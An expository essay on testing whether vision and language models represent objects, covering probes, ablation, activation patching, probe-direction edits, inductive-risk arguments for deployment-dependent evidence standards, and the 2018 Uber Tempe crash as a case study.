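If a probe could tell two hidden balls apart however they got behind the screen, the model would carry information about individual objects, but it might not use that information. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes as the claim predicts. These experiments can also mislead, because changing one thing in a network usually changes others.

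### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use this information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding's examples are about language, but the criteria apply just as well to objects.

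For a same-object probe, the property Z is the label of a pair of patches, "same" or "different", and h is the activations of the pair. The activations carry this much information about the label:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left afterwards. The difference is the information the activations carry about the label. A probe's average loss can't be smaller than H(Z | h), so subtracting that loss from H(Z) gives a lower limit on the information. In the data of Li and colleagues, 72.6% of pairs are "different", so H(Z) is about 0.85 bits. If a probe had an average loss of 0.35 bits on new images, the activations would carry at least 0.50 bits about the label. But a probe that read only closeness from the activations could reach the same figure.

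To test whether a system uses information about a property, Harding asks for an intervention that makes probes for that property less certain but barely changes the predictions of probes for other properties. The system uses the information if its output then gets worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model is counting mugs in a picture where two white mugs touch. The experimenter removes the information about which patches belong together but keeps category, colour and position. If the model now miscounts the mugs, it was using the grouping. If it still counts two but calls them bowls, the intervention has damaged something else. The experimenter can also check that the model's answer stays the same for a question that doesn't depend on grouping, such as the colour of the wall.

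A model can represent objects and still represent them incorrectly. Suppose the model counts the two touching mugs as one. The experimenter edits the activations so that, for pairs with one patch on each mug, the probe's prediction changes from "same" to the correct "different". If the model's answer changes from one to two, the mistake came from a misrepresentation of the grouping. If the answer stays the same, the mistake probably arose elsewhere, such as in how later layers count.

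Nobody can check that an edit leaves every other property unchanged. Harding advises checking many, since training another probe takes little work. For objects, the obvious properties to check are the alternatives already listed, such as closeness, texture and category. Sometimes no edit will change one property without changing another, and Harding accepts that it may then be indeterminate which of the two the activations represent. For example, a network trained only on pictures where every object had a closed outline might have no separate states for objects and closed outlines.

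### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman proposes that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about both the streets and the ink available at the printing works. It represents only the streets to a driver, because nothing the driver does depends on the ink.

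Harding requires that a representation can be wrong, but Yetman doesn't. Harding includes this criterion because misrepresentation should help to explain a system's failures, just as representation helps to explain its successes. Yetman replies that a system can fail with an accurate representation and succeed with an inaccurate one. For example, a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything except the highways.

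This is a good objection to Harding's test, but a weaker one to the criterion. If the later layers of the counting model used grouping information backwards, correcting the grouping could make the count worse, and the test would not detect the misrepresentation. But the criterion requires only that the activations *could* be wrong. Yetman's own example seems to meet it, because the map is wrong about the side streets however well the driver does. If we dropped the requirement that error be possible, the disjunction problem would return, because a network that merged two identical mugs would never count as wrong.

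Whether the criterion is needed also depends on what the researcher wants to explain. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out conditions for saying that a language model has beliefs, and calls the criterion redundant for that purpose. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing glasses that flip the image. The wearer reaches left for things on the right, yet the wearer's visual states carry as much information as anyone's. If representing only means carrying information, the wearer has misrepresented nothing. Errors appear once we assume a goal, such as picking things up, or a limited way of reading the information. Either assumption moves us to usable information, the middle of their three levels. A linear probe can support a claim at this level, but not at the strictest one, which requires that the information is actually used.

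Baker and colleagues don't consider the strictest level the only correct one, because different research needs different notions of representation. But Harding's criterion of use and Yetman's conditions on behaviour and causal role both belong at the strictest level, so claims at that level require an intervention.

### Removing information

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes or scrambles part of the activations. It can rule out the possibility that the probe reads information the model doesn't use.

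*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies tiny transformers that process sequences of nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing the part of the activations that these probes relied on had almost no effect. Performance collapsed when a single attention link, to the most recent bracket still open, was blocked. The networks apparently looked up which bracket to close without using the depth. Likewise, a vision model could have a readable same-object signal but count mugs by counting handles instead of using that signal.

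Ablation can also remove information other than the information being tested. Suppose that a grouping probe reads one direction in the activations, a category probe reads another, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. If we delete everything along the grouping direction, the category probe reads a signal along its own direction at only 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 of its original strength. Performance might then fall because the model has lost category information. Harding makes this criticism of a popular method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the directions it uses, until no linear probe works. Even then, a nonlinear probe can sometimes recover the information the method was meant to remove.

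One precaution is to remove something else of the same size as a comparison. In *From Edges to Depth* (2026), removing one direction out of 768 from a vision transformer's activations raised the error in depth estimates by 165%, while removing any other tested direction raised it by less than 1%. General damage can't explain the difference. But the error measures how well depth can be decoded, so the comparison locates the information without showing what the network does with it.

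Ablation can also miss information that the model does use. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time. Preventing only one would not have saved the house. If a network carries the grouping in two places, removing it from only one may change nothing. The experimenter has to try removing it from each place and then from both.

### Swapping activations between inputs

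In activation patching, researchers replace activations with those from another input instead of deleting them. If the output moves towards the answer for the other input, the swapped activations influence the answer.

Huang and Chang used this method on their counting model. One image showed a small square and a rectangle, and the other showed only the square. When they copied the square's middle-layer activations from the second image into the first, the model's answer changed from 2 to 1, even though the rectangle's activations were still in place. The square's patches must therefore have carried information about the rest of the image by the middle layers, perhaps including the count itself, so it would be a mistake to assume that the swap moved only information about the square.

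A swap transfers everything that differs between the two inputs. If one picture shows two patches on the same mug and the other shows them on a mug and a bowl, a swap between the pictures changes category as well as grouping. The swap can rule out category only if all the objects are mugs. Harding adds that the method assumes the model represented the second input correctly. That assumption may be in doubt when the question is whether a model misrepresents something.

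Swapping activations between real inputs can produce a combination that never occurs naturally. Suppose two numbers in a network, x and y, are always equal, both 0 for one object and both 1 for two. The network's answer depends on y, but another unit adds 1 to the answer whenever x exceeds y by more than 0.5, which never happens on ordinary inputs. If an experimenter changes only x from 0 to 1, that unit switches on and the answer changes, which wrongly suggests that the network normally uses x.

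*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if leaving that range doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate hidden pathways like the one in the example. As *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, it is hard to tell which has happened, because nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

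Researchers can at least measure how unusual the changed activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that in experiments on a language model's stated confidence, the cosine similarity between changed and original activations stayed above 0.99. A value just above 0.99 would still be unusual, because the middle 90% of natural pairs had similarities between 0.997 and 1.000. Better evidence against general disruption is that the interventions moved activations about equally far at several positions in the text, but the main effect was specific to one of them.

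### Editing along a probe's direction

A probe also makes a more precise edit possible. If a linear probe uses a certain direction to classify a square as "mine", an experimenter can add a vector along that direction so that the probe classifies the square as "yours". A good result rules out more than the possibility that the information is present but unused, because the output has to change in a particular way and not just get worse.

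The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. As Yetman recounts, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a probe to read whether each square held the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or none. They then edited the model's activations to flip a piece. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, although its input still described the original one. Random damage to the activations would be unlikely to produce moves that fit a different position.

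For objects, the experimenter could edit two touching mugs from "same" to "different" and ask the model to count them. But the edit might also make the model treat the mugs as farther apart, or as different kinds of thing. Harding suggests choosing the edit by minimising

error on the new grouping + λ × change in the predictions of other probes

Here the other probes would cover closeness, category and texture, and λ sets how strongly to protect them. This can protect only properties that have a trained probe.

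The layer where a probe works best may not be the best place to edit. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) cites research in which steering a language model by a user's attributes required editing beyond the layer where a probe read them best. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe along one direction pointed to a broad range of layers, from 0 to 15, but the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5. In another model, the probe clearly worked better at some layers than others, but editing along a single direction had no effect.

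An edit can also seem to work because the experimenter measures the wrong thing. Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, edited a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. They added a vector along the direction from which a probe read an object's horizontal position. The probe's reading moved the right way in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 of 60 for an equally long vector along a direction that the probe couldn't read. Wang and Gao call this their strongest causal evidence, but a probe responds to changes along its own direction, so we should expect roughly this result whether or not the model uses the information. To test whether the model uses it, they would have needed to ask the model whether the object was now to the left of its neighbour.

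### Shuffling the same-object signal

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether DINOv2-Large uses its grouping information. They assumed that each patch's activations at layer 18 are the sum of a feature part, which encodes properties such as texture and shape, and an object part, which encodes which other patches belong to the same object. They isolated the object part with their same-object probe, which is about 90% accurate at that layer.

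They then shuffled the object parts among the patches of an image, so that a patch on a mug might receive the object part of a patch on the wall. In a separate experiment, which they call injection, they used the correct outlines to give every patch the average object part of its own object.

To measure the effect, they trained new segmentation heads, networks that use the activations to divide a picture into regions. Semantic segmentation labels regions by category, so two mugs can be one region, while instance segmentation has to separate them. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the area covered by either, averaged over regions. The last row gives the loss that DINOv2 was trained to reduce, so lower is better.

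| | Unchanged | Half shuffled | Fully shuffled | Half injected | Fully injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance segmentation | 35.14 | 31.39 | 28.19 | 36.37 | 37.02 |
| Semantic segmentation | 44.14 | 41.03 | 39.20 | 44.91 | 43.59 |
| Training loss | 0.6182 | 0.6591 | 0.6749 | not measured | not measured |

Full shuffling lowered the instance segmentation score by a fifth and the semantic segmentation score by only about a ninth. Full injection raised instance segmentation by 1.88 points but slightly lowered semantic segmentation. These results are partly what we would expect if the object part contained the grouping information.

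But shuffling also moves whatever else is in the object part, which may well include information about closeness and category, since both influence the probe's predictions. The drop in semantic segmentation performance fits that explanation, although grouping might also help a network recognise categories. Shuffling also creates combinations that DINOv2 would rarely, if ever, produce, such as a patch with the features of a mug and the object part of a wall.

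The new heads can also adapt to the shuffling, which would hide some of the damage. With injection, they receive activations that already contain information from the correct outlines, so they could improve even if DINOv2 never used the grouping. The training loss is better evidence about the model because it measures what DINOv2 learned to do. It rose by 9%, but the main results don't include the rise from shuffling an equally large part of the activations that had nothing to do with objects.

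Li and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not establish a causal relationship" between object binding and performance on later tasks. That is accurate, but their abstract makes the stronger claim that the signal "actively guides attention". They support this claim with correlations of 0.163 and 0.201 between the same-object score and the model's attention in the middle layers. These correlations account for only about 3% and 4% of the variation, and they could also arise because neighbouring patches tend both to attend to each other and to belong to the same object.

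A better comparison would swap the object parts of the activations between pairs of patches. In a picture of two identical mugs, an experimenter could swap them between a patch on the left mug and one on the right. The control would be a swap between two patches on the same mug, the same distance apart. Both swaps keep the category the same and should disturb the activations by a similar amount, which the experimenter can check, but only the swap between mugs changes which patches belong together. The experimenter would then apply a segmentation head trained on the unchanged model, without retraining it. If the head confused the mugs only after swaps between them, then closeness, category and general damage would be poor explanations. If DINOv2's training loss also rose more after those swaps, that would be evidence that the model itself uses the grouping.

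### Swapping colours and positions

Researchers can also change the picture instead of editing the activations directly. This avoids unnatural activations, but it tests only what the answers depend on and doesn't identify which internal state is responsible.

Wang and Gao rendered 50 scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. They made two copies of each scene, one in which the objects swapped only their colours and one in which they swapped only their positions. They asked a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same questions about all three versions and counted how often its answer about a copy differed from its answer about the original.

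| Question | Colours swapped | Positions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer to a third? | 41.0% | 48.6% |
| Is one object to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another? | 3.5% | 7.3% |

Wang and Gao conclude from the distance questions that the model relies heavily on colour. They reason that a model that used position wouldn't change its answer when only the colours changed.

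However, the questions identify objects by colour. One asks whether the purple sphere or the cyan cube is closer to the magenta cube. After the colour swap, no object has its original colour, so "the magenta cube" refers to a different cube or to nothing. The correct answer may have changed, and a model that made no mistakes about the layout would then change its answer too. The 41.0% figure counts these correct changes together with real mistakes.

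The model seems to have largely ignored the layout on questions about left, right, front and behind. When objects exchange places, the one on the left will often end up on the right, so the correct answer should often change. But the model changed its answer only 7.3% of the time.

The experimenter can fix both problems by renaming the objects in the question after a colour swap, so that it still asks about the same three things, and by working out the new correct answer after a position swap. Counting correct answers in each version would then show whether the model follows the objects or their colours.

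### Binding names to attributes in text

If a text says that Alice lives in Shanghai and Bob lives in Paris, a language model has to connect each person with the right city. Li and colleagues describe an early study of this, *How do language models bind entities in context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), which found that the activations contain a code, the binding ID, that links a subject to its attribute. Editing the code can swap the links, so that the model connects Alice with Paris and Bob with Shanghai, which is evidence that the model uses the code.

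Dai and colleagues continued this work in 2024, and later research extended it to pictures. Wang and Gao report that Kang and colleagues (2026) found "spatial IDs" that vision-language models use to connect words with locations, and that editing these IDs can change a model's answer about where something is.

Finding binding IDs in a language model does not show that the model represents physical objects. Presumably the same kind of code could connect a rumour with its source or a meeting with its date, and rumours and meetings are not physical objects. The text also gives the model names as separate words, whereas a vision model has to work out which image patches belong together. Harding distinguishes properties of a text, such as which noun a verb goes with, from properties of the world. An experiment that edits binding IDs may show only that the model represents properties of the text.

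The comparison between solid things and sand suggests a test. In one story, Alice and Bob each put a mug into an empty sink. In another, they each pour in a glass of water. The sink ends up with two mugs in the first story and a single body of water in the second. The two items have separate names in both stories, so a code that only keeps names apart should treat the stories alike. If the model represents the physical things, its codes for the two mugs should stay separate, while its codes for the two portions of water should merge or stop affecting its answers about what is in the sink.

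## Whether the standard should depend on deployment

Suppose a company trains a vision model to search people's photographs. A same-object probe on the model does well except when two identical things touch, which seldom happens in those photographs. A warehouse then installs the same model in a robot that picks boxes, where identical boxes touch all day. The warehouse has good reason to ask for more tests, but moving the model from the photo app to the robot does not seem to change whether it represents objects.

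Deployment, the use people put a model to, might change what the model represents, or it might change only how much evidence people need before they rely on the claim that the model represents objects. Moving the model from the photo company to the warehouse changed nothing inside it, so a probe gives the same output for a given picture in both places. But perhaps the warehouse should still reject a claim that the photo company was right to accept.

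### One standard or several

The simplest position is that one standard should apply to every use. Whether a network distinguishes two identical mugs is a fact about the network, regardless of who is asking. A common standard also lets readers compare studies and stops developers from getting a weak model accepted by describing its use as harmless. Researchers also usually don't know who will rely on their published results. *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, which uses insecticide research as its case, argues that the usual reason for weighing the consequences of error does not apply when scientists address the public.

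That reason comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he argues that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we should demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. By the same reasoning, the photo company and the warehouse can reasonably disagree about whether to accept the claim from the same probe results.

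The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he imagines a test of whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The evidence might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not for vaccinating children, even though the hypothesis is the same in both cases. A scientist who accepts or rejects it will therefore give the wrong answer for one of those uses. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would be too strict for every less risky use. Jeffrey proposes that scientists report a probability and let each user decide.

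Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability of 95% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, which again requires deciding whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't need to accept that hypothesis either, though he admitted his view had serious difficulties. With probes, researchers can get most of the benefit without settling the dispute. They can publish how often the probe was right on touching identical objects, on distant patches and so on, and each user can decide whether those numbers are good enough.

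*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) points out that published numbers still depend on earlier choices. Users can't correct for these choices if they don't see them. One of Douglas's examples is testing dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, on laboratory animals. In a given experiment, if researchers require a larger difference in cancer rates before they count it as real, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. Douglas argues that researchers should consider the consequences of error when they choose methods and classify data, not just when they draw a conclusion.

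Probe studies involve similar choices. For example, the study of figure and ground in 25 vision transformers left out patches that contained both. This hardly matters for photo search, but a robot that grips boxes has to locate exactly where each one ends. Warehouse operators who saw only the final accuracy would not know that the test had left out the hardest patches.

Douglas argues that the consequences of error help determine how much evidence is enough, but are not evidence themselves. A crash would be terrible, but that doesn't change how likely it is that a car's network represents objects.

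### Working out the threshold

We can calculate how sure a user needs to be. Let p be the probability that an alternative is true, so that the claim about objects is false. W is the cost of wrongly accepting the claim, and M is the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting has an expected cost of pW, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − p)M. Accepting is better if

pW < (1 − p)M, which means p < M/(W + M)

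Only the ratio of W to M matters. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for photo search, the user should accept the claim when p is below 50%. If W is 99 times M, as it might be for a car, the user should accept the claim only when p is below 1%.

The warehouse may be somewhere in between. Suppose its robot would make 10,000 picks a day, 20% of them involving identical boxes that touch each other, and a robot relying on the alternative would get half of those wrong. If each of these 1,000 daily errors costs £2.50 and the robot otherwise saves £500 a day, wrongly accepting the claim costs a net £2,000 a day, while wrongly rejecting it forgoes the £500 saving. The threshold for the probability that the claim is wrong is therefore 500/(2,000 + 500), or 20%.

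This example shows that W depends on both how often a difficult case occurs and how bad each error is. A user can safely ignore a rare alternative if errors do little harm, but perhaps not if a single error could kill someone.

A test changes p only if the claim and the alternative predict different results. If the model passes, the new probability of the alternative is

p′ = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

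Here a is the chance of passing if the alternative is true, and b is the chance of passing if the claim is true. Suppose p starts at 30%. The table shows how passing different tests changes p, using invented values for a and b.

| Tests passed | a | b | New value of p | Uses that should accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30% | Photo search |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 30% | Photo search |
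| Touching identical boxes | 0.10 | 0.95 | 4.3% | Photo search, robot |
| Touching identical boxes and a second, equally good test | 0.10 each | 0.95 each | 0.5% | All three |

The ordinary photographs make no difference, however many there are, because a model that relied on the alternative would do equally well on them. So if risky uses require more evidence, it has to be evidence that separates objects from the alternatives. The last row also holds only if the two tests are independent. If both used the same camera and the same brand of box, the second would add less evidence.

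The formula assumes that the user must accept or reject the claim now, but they could also pay for another test. With a 4.3% chance that the claim is false, the car company would do best to reject it if no further test were available, with an expected loss of about 0.96. A perfect test would remove that loss, so it would be worth up to 0.96 to the company. The photo company, with W and M both equal to 1, would accept the claim with an expected loss of only 0.043. A perfect test priced at 0.2 would therefore be worth buying for the car company but not for the photo company.

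In practice, nobody knows p this precisely, and people will disagree about how bad a death is. The formula is more useful for checking whether a disagreement changes the decision. If one engineer thinks p is 5% and another thinks it is 15%, both should accept the claim for the robot and reject it for the car. When W is far larger than M, the formula mainly shows how little a test can achieve. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before deciding that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. If W is a million times M, the threshold is about one in a million, and no probe test on a few thousand pairs of patches could justify that much confidence.

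### Can use change what a model represents?

In the positions discussed so far, deployment changes only how much evidence is needed. A third position is that whether a model represents something depends on the task. Harding defines representation relative to a task D, which the researcher specifies as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. A model's activations could then represent objects relative to photo search but not relative to box picking. This makes the claim easier to test, because D determines which pictures to use and what counts as worse performance.

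Yetman objects in *Representation in large language models* that this loses generality. If someone has a map of Toronto, that should help explain how they get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and how they get between any other two places in the city. Saying only that they have a map for that one trip explains much less. Yetman thinks a general account should refer to a system's behaviour towards a feature across many tasks, though he doesn't consider the loss of generality a serious fault given Harding's aim of making claims about particular language tasks testable.

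Yetman is right that we want the general claim, but it needs evidence from more than one task. If a model separates identical mugs, boxes and zebras and uses this information for counting, searching and grasping, it is reasonable to drop the task from the claim.

Task-relative claims have a more serious problem when D is too easy. Suppose no picture in D contains two things of the same category. The labels "same object" and "same category" then agree on every pair of patches, so activations that meet Harding's criteria for one property also meet them for the other. The statement "relative to D, the model represents objects" could be true of a model that would treat any two identical boxes as one object, and a reader couldn't tell this from the words "relative to D".

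The fourth position builds on theories such as Shea's, which tie what a system represents to its function. A model's function could change while people use it. Suppose the warehouse's owners try 20 models, keep the one that picks best, and retrain it every night on its failed grasps. After a year, the model has its grouping signal because that signal separates boxes. The best argument for this position is that a representation should help to explain why a system succeeds, and this system now succeeds by separating boxes.

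Even on this view, the model wouldn't represent something new on the day it arrived in the warehouse, because no selection or learning would have happened there yet. It is also hard to say which processes count. Harding notes that language models go through several stages of training with different goals, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt gives a model a new function. People also select among finished models by abandoning the less successful ones. A single model could have several functions by these criteria.

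Retraining changes the model's weights, so the old probe results may no longer hold and the researcher should repeat the tests. If the owners only selected the model from a group of 20, its activations are the same as before. We might describe those activations differently after a year of success, but we would predict the same errors.

Whether use can change what a model represents depends partly on what "represent" means. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. Information about the texture of the walls is useless to it until it starts looking for a place to climb out. If representing only means carrying information, the rat's brain represented the texture all along. If it means carrying *useful* information, the rat's brain began to represent the texture when the rat's goal changed. If it means that the system uses the information, engineers can change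 what a vision model represents without altering the model, by connecting it to a new controller that uses different parts of its activations.

### Photo search, box picking and an unknown obstacle

The table shows how the alternatives might be sorted for three uses. The thresholds are the ones calculated above.

| Use | Threshold for p | Alternatives to test | Alternatives to set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
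| Searching photographs | 50% | Image layout, texture | Category, substance, motion, events |
| Picking identical boxes | 20% | Closeness, category, texture, parts | Substance, events |
| Braking for an unknown obstacle | 1% | Category, motion, substance, texture, hiding | Whether two things side by side count as one |

When someone searches their photographs for "mug", it doesn't matter if the model treats two mugs as one, so a test of the model doesn't need to rule out that it represents only categories. Reliance on image layout matters more, because in many photographs the mug isn't in the middle. Reliance on texture matters too if a search for someone's cat returns a cushion with a cat print. But the company that runs the search can check for these problems by looking at the results, and it may not need to claim that the model represents objects. If it adds a feature for finding photographs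 of exactly two dogs, it will have to test whether the model distinguishes between dogs of the same breed.

The robot will usually see identical boxes side by side. Singal's probe made more mistakes when two different objects shared a category, so the test should use the warehouse's own boxes, with pairs of patches on touching boxes, matched for distance, from the robot's own camera. It should also cover parts, because a robot that treats a loose flap as a separate object may try to lift the flap. The test can skip substances if everything comes in rigid boxes, but not if the warehouse also stores rice in soft bags. Tracking hidden boxes is unimportant as long as the robot takes a new picture before each pick.

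The labels must also suit the task. Two boxes taped together are two products in the stock system but one object for the gripper, since lifting either box lifts both. They are one object by Spelke's definition, which is the right label for planning a lift.

A self-driving car has to avoid things that nobody has named, such as a mattress in the road. The main alternative for a probe to rule out is therefore category, because a model that recognises only familiar kinds of thing may miss the mattress. The car has to register an object that isn't moving, but it shouldn't brake hard for a cloud of steam. It also has to keep track of a child who runs behind a parked van. V-JEPA 2's predictions did poorly on simple hidden objects, often within a second, so a car company shouldn't assume that a video model can do this. The car has to stop for two people standing side by side in the road whether its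 model counts one obstacle or two, but the count matters if they walk off in different directions.

### A pedestrian with three labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but did not correctly predict that she would cross the car's path until it was too late.

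The software sorted whatever it detected into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other". It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its category. But whenever the category changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions. The table shows how this affected the predicted path of the woman in Tempe.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
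|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between staying still and moving along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
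| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Calculating a velocity requires at least two positions at different times, so each new label made the woman appear to be standing still. At a typical walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, someone covers 5.6 metres in four seconds, which is more than the width of a lane there (about 4.1 metres).

Keeping the past positions might not have been enough. When the label stayed the same for a moment, the software used them but still predicted that the woman would travel along the lane, which was the goal it gave to vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane. So classification caused two problems, because a change of label erased her history and the labels supplied the wrong goal. A pedestrian label might not have helped much either. The software gave pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing if it had continuously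 classified someone as a pedestrian.

After the crash, Uber's engineers changed both features. The new software kept an object's past positions when its category changed and treated crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the collision. But that version included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the past positions contributed.

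The crash also had causes other than the software. The person who was supposed to supervise the car was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB also criticised the company's oversight and safety culture. Because the company was worried about false alarms, it had also designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second while checking the danger. This was a judgement about W and M. Braking hard for nothing is a real drawback, but at over 40 miles per hour the car travelled nearly 20 metres during that second.

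The NTSB's findings show that testing the claim "this car represents objects" would have required changing an object's label while it was halfway across the road and checking that its track continued. A test of whether the car had noticed something would have given a reassuring result, since it detected the woman in time. The findings concern a complete driving system, so they aren't evidence about how often neural networks confuse objects with categories.

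### Limiting where a system may operate

Limiting the conditions a safety claim covers makes the claim easier to support. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the machine-learning component of an emergency brake that responds to pedestrians, and limits the conditions in which it is meant to work.

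Such limits can make an alternative irrelevant. If a braking system may operate only on roads without parked vehicles, for example, the developers have less need to show that it keeps track of people who walk behind them. The limits also make the system less useful, and someone has to make sure it stays within them. Uber's software enforced one limit by preventing anyone from switching on automated driving away from a mapped route. The human operators were responsible for others, such as avoiding heavy rain.

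Limits on deployment help only if they exclude the difficult cases. Uber allowed tests at up to 45 miles per hour in most weather, by day or night, and the car in Tempe was within these limits. The limits didn't exclude people crossing away from crosswalks. Operators told the NTSB that they met such people routinely, and their training had covered them. A person in the middle of the road was therefore a routine case for this car, more like a false barn in Goldman's district than a painted mule in a normal zoo.

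Limits can also make a mistake less harmful. Jeffrey remarks that someone who tries the ice on a lake can't arrange to fall in only part way, but a company testing a car has more control over the harm. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it kept its cars to a one-mile loop and a maximum of 25 miles per hour, with two people in each car. A car has about 3.2 times as much kinetic energy at 45 miles per hour as at 25, so a mistake at the lower speed is likely to be less serious. With a lower W, the company can reasonably proceed with a higher p and collect evidence as it goes.

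### When the use changes

A standard that requires more evidence where errors do more harm must account for models that people move from one use to another. Suppose a probe is right on 98% of distant pairs of patches, 93% of neighbouring pairs that look different and 71% of neighbouring pairs that look identical. The table shows the probe's overall accuracy for two invented mixtures of these pairs.

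| | Distant | Neighbouring, look different | Neighbouring, look identical | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 60% | 39% | 1% | 95.8% |
| Warehouse | 10% | 10% | 80% | 75.9% |

The model and the probe are the same in both rows. The warehouse could work out that it should expect about 76% if the photo company published the three separate scores, but not if it published only the 95.8% figure or only its verdict, "this model represents objects". So the warehouse can reuse the photo company's evidence, but it has to decide again whether to accept the claim, using its own W and M.

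Developers of general-purpose models don't know who will use the model or for what, so they can't calculate W or choose a task D that covers every use. Jeffrey's argument is strongest here. He pointed out that a scientific law is relevant to so many different decisions that there is no single measure of the harm from wrongly accepting it. The same is true of an unqualified claim that a widely used vision model represents objects. The model's developers can publish separate scores for the main alternatives, and anyone who builds a product with the model can test the remaining ones.

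Developers should not leave all the testing to users, though. Many users have neither the skill nor the money to run these tests, and they will trust the developers. Douglas makes a similar point about scientists, whose statements carry authority and can do damage if they are wrong. Also, if 1,000 small companies each lose £5,000 by relying on the same false claim, they lose £5 million in total, even though a £100,000 test would not have been worth the cost to any one of them. The developers could run that test once for everyone.

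Developers can also take advantage of a flexible standard. A company that wants to say its model represents objects could describe the intended use narrowly, underestimate W, or test only against alternatives it expects to beat. For example, it could choose distance, which a probe can beat with the help of category alone. The company could then report truthfully that it had "tested the alternatives relevant to the intended use".

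A fixed standard would prevent some of this, but developers could train a model specifically to pass its tests. It seems better for someone outside the company, with no interest in the model passing, to choose which alternatives to test before seeing any results, preferably with help from people who work where the model will be used. The warehouse's staff know which boxes get stuck together, just as the operators in Tempe knew that people crossed in the middle of the road.

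### Naming the alternatives in the claim

Another reply to the whole dispute is that a claim should name the alternatives it excludes. For the warehouse, with invented results, it might read:

In pictures from the fixed cameras above the packing line, a quadratic probe on layer 18 of the vision model correctly classified 1,940 of 2,000 pairs of patches (97%) as being on the same box or on different boxes. The boxes were touching and identical, and half of the pairs were on the same box. Same-box and different-box pairs had the same distances and directions between patches. Closeness, category and printed texture therefore cannot fully explain the result. The tests did not cover soft bags, transparent packaging, boxes hidden from the camera, or whether the robot's controller uses this information. The result applies only to the current weights.

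Whether this statement is true doesn't depend on how anyone uses the model, which is what supporters of a single standard wanted. The photo company and the warehouse can both accept it as a report of the evidence and still disagree about whether the evidence is good enough for them. A warehouse that sells rice can see that it needs another test. Because the statement doesn't claim that the model represents objects "for picking boxes", it can be combined with results from other tasks, which partly answers Yetman's objection.

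The number of pairs matters as well as the score. If a probe makes no errors on 300 independent pairs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 independent pairs without an error. This may be possible for boxes on a packing line, but it is much harder for strange objects on a road, because it is difficult to collect 30,000 of them and even harder to know that they resemble the next one the system will encounter.

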